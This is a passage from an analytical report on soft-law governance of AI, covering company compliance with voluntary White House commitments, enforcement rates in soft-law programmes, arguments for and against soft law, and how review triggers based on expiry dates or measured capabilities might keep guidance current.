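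The agency meets the policy's requirements on paper. It names two accountable officials, describes its uses of AI and says it keeps an internal register. One revision replaced the chief technology officer with the head of an AI branch as an accountable official, but the text still gives the technology officer "primary responsibility" for carrying out parts of the policy. The text also still describes an AI tool for evaluating bids as coming "in February 2026", although a change note from December 2025 describes it as already in use.

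These slips are minor, but the agency that made them should know the rules best. A central office that only checks whether each agency has published a statement would miss such slips. The statement also doesn't show whether staff follow the agency's instruction to verify what AI tells them. The agency would have to audit a sample of their work to find out.

### Scoring companies against their promises

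The most detailed study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers commitments made in 2023. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for 16 companies, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

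The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which joined a year after most of the others, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The answers to individual questions varied even more.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
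|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every danger on the agreed list | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support projects that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that also served their business, since customers want to know what a model can do. They did worst on some of the costly ones. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the other five scored at most two out of three. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits these scores, which put the average at no more than 21%.

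Some low scores may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail and never promised to publish most of this evidence. Some high scores are generous, because Wang and colleagues gave points for watermarking to companies that make no images or audio. The study also cannot show how much difference the promises made, because companies would have described their products' abilities without them.

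Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments more than bad faith. The White House created no way to monitor them, and some wording, such as "advancing privacy", is too vague to show what would count as a failure. They recommend precise commitments, tailored to what each company does and backed by public evidence, such as a report six months after signing. The September 2026 accord addresses part of this with outside auditors.

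### How many programmes have any enforcement

Weak monitoring was already common before ChatGPT. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant describe the 634 soft-law programmes on AI in their Arizona State University database. Governments created 36% of them, and only about 30% of all the programmes publicly mentioned any way of enforcing or implementing them.

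Even 30% overstates how many had real enforcement, because the category includes staff training, an internal committee or a budget as well as checks by an outside body. The types of programme listed in *Soft law 2.0* help explain the low share, since 79% were statements of principle, recommendations or strategies, and under 3% were certification schemes or similar voluntary programmes. The database stops at 2019, so it cannot show whether later issuers did better, though few of the documents compared here provide for monitoring.

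### The case for soft law

Marchant knows these figures and still defends soft law. Besides being quick to revise, it can cover concerns outside any regulator's remit and apply across borders. Several issuers can also try different approaches at once and drop the ones that fail. Marchant compares soft law with what would otherwise exist. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant recalls people insisting 15 years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, and notes that the United States still had no law specific to it.

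Ryan Hagemann, Jennifer Huddleston Skees and Adam Thierer made a similar argument in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (2018). They found that American agencies were already governing driverless cars, drones and other new technologies largely through guidance, workshops and negotiated codes, because Congress seldom acted, and they expected this to continue whether or not people liked it. Hagemann (2024) described Singapore's and Japan's AI frameworks as developing into a regional system of overlapping expectations that no national legislature could have created alone.

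*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, examines when states choose hard or soft law. It treats hardness as a matter of degree that depends on how binding a rule is, how precise it is, and whether a third party has the power to interpret and apply it. States tend to prefer softer arrangements when they are uncertain about the future, want to protect their sovereignty or cannot agree on details. They accept harder ones when each is strongly tempted to cheat and the others would struggle to notice.

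Their account fits ordinary office use of AI well. Nobody knew in 2023 how officials would use chatbots, and a department gains little by ignoring its own advice. Frontier AI is a harder case. Its future is very uncertain, which favours soft law, but competing developers have reasons to cut corners on safety, and outsiders can rarely see when they do.

### Where soft law is weakest

Soft law has the least effect on those with the most reason to ignore it. Marchant accepts this, writing that only responsible companies comply and that companies are unlikely to follow guidelines that hurt their profits, such as advice not to manipulate users. The low scores on weight security and insider threats are consistent with this concern.

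Marchant answers that other institutions can supply the missing pressure. Leading journals will not publish stem cell research that breaks agreed standards, and scientists need to publish. Fear of legislation can also work, as when video game publishers created their own age ratings to avoid government regulation. But such pressure depends on outsiders controlling something the company needs. Banks, for example, could refuse to buy from an AI developer that has not had an independent audit. The threat of legislation is weaker in a country whose president has expressly ruled out licensing, although the export controls of June 2026 were a reminder to developers that the government had other powers.

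Critics also fear that soft law delays legislation. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, argued in "Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law" (*Technology and Society*, 2021) that each new set of principles looks like progress and postpones changing the law. The EU and California have since turned earlier guidelines or promises into binding rules, while the US federal government has had several rounds of voluntary commitments since 2023 but no general AI statute.

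A public body can withdraw its own guidance overnight. The US patent office withdrew all of its 2024 advice on AI-assisted inventions after 21 months. Binding rules did not always last longer. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, but nobody cancelled the promises that companies had made to Biden's White House. The budget office's safeguards survived partly because an older statute required a memo of that kind.

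Chief Justice Bell was also able to correct an excessive ban in ten weeks because guidance is easy to reverse. An issuer could keep most of that advantage by tightening rules immediately but giving notice, reasons and a comparison of the old and new texts before removing a safeguard. The British government gave no such notice when it narrowed its rule on human checks in the Playbook.

Being able to revise guidance easily helps least when the harm is permanent. If an official puts a chatbot's wrong figure in a report, someone can correct the report and the department can improve its guidance. If someone steals a frontier model's weights, revising the guidance won't get them back, because the thief can copy them any number of times. The same applies if a developer publishes a model's weights and the model later turns out to help people make biological weapons.

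Defenders of soft law can argue that a statute written after a danger appears would probably arrive even later than guidance, but a legislature can also authorize an agency in advance to act quickly. Existing export control powers let the US government stop access to Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch. Voluntary restraint can also work before any harm occurs, as with Claude Mythos Preview, but only if the first developer to reach a dangerous capability is cautious.

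### Expiry dates, reviews and triggers

Reformers often propose expiry dates, after which a text lapses unless the issuer renews it. It would make more sense to put these on statements about what AI cannot do, and to leave duties in force until someone replaces them. If the New South Wales practice note had been due to lapse after a year, its protections for confidential documents would have ended during an unfinished review. An expiry date also forces the issuer to make a decision, but not to think hard about it. The English judiciary twice reissued its guidance with the sentence about unconvincing chatbots unchanged, and it could have renewed an expiring text just as easily.

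Public bodies that set fixed review dates have a reasonable record of keeping to them. Japan's ministries have kept to March and China's committee to September, and Britain reviewed its first note for officials only a few weeks later than promised. Promises without a date, such as Bell's promise of periodic reviews, work less well. Even an annual review can be too slow for guidance on AI agents, since Claude models' scores on the OSWorld test roughly quadrupled in 11 months.

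Review could instead depend on a measured capability. The judiciary might have promised to reconsider its sentence about legal reasoning once any public chatbot scored six out of ten on the questions in English law that Linklaters uses. OpenAI's o1 passed that mark two months before the second edition, so the review would have been due before that edition came out. That threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, but almost any sensible one would have led someone to look at the evidence.

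This only works if someone runs the test regularly, pays for it and keeps the questions out of models' training data. A score can also mislead if real cases are messier than the questions. A capability trigger only covers abilities the drafters thought of. England's education department would probably not have set one in January 2025 for chatbots that flatter children, so issuers would still need to revise their guidance after incidents.

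Developers' safety frameworks already use capability thresholds, and the June 2026 order uses a hacking test to decide which models the government may see early. Public bodies could use the same method for their own staff. A department might let agents read files now and agree to reconsider whether they may send payments once they pass a particular test of resisting hidden instructions.

None of these remedies makes people follow the guidance. The most promising way to do that is to tie the guidance to a duty that someone already enforces. Courts have gone furthest, since a lawyer who cites a fake case risks costs, fines or discipline whatever the AI guidance recommends. Governments can put the duty in binding rules and leave the details to guidance, as Canada does with its directive on automated decisions. Binding rules are harder to correct than guidance, so they should contain only what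 is unlikely to change.

Penalties still depend on someone noticing the breach, and a rule can make breaches easier to notice. Quebec's Court of Appeal encourages people to include hyperlinks to reliable copies of the cases they cite, which its spokesperson said reduces the risk of hallucinated sources. British Columbia's Provincial Court also recommends links, along with the page or paragraph containing the legal principle. A clerk can click the link to check that the case is real, then read the paragraph to see whether it supports the argument, without having to know whether anyone used AI.
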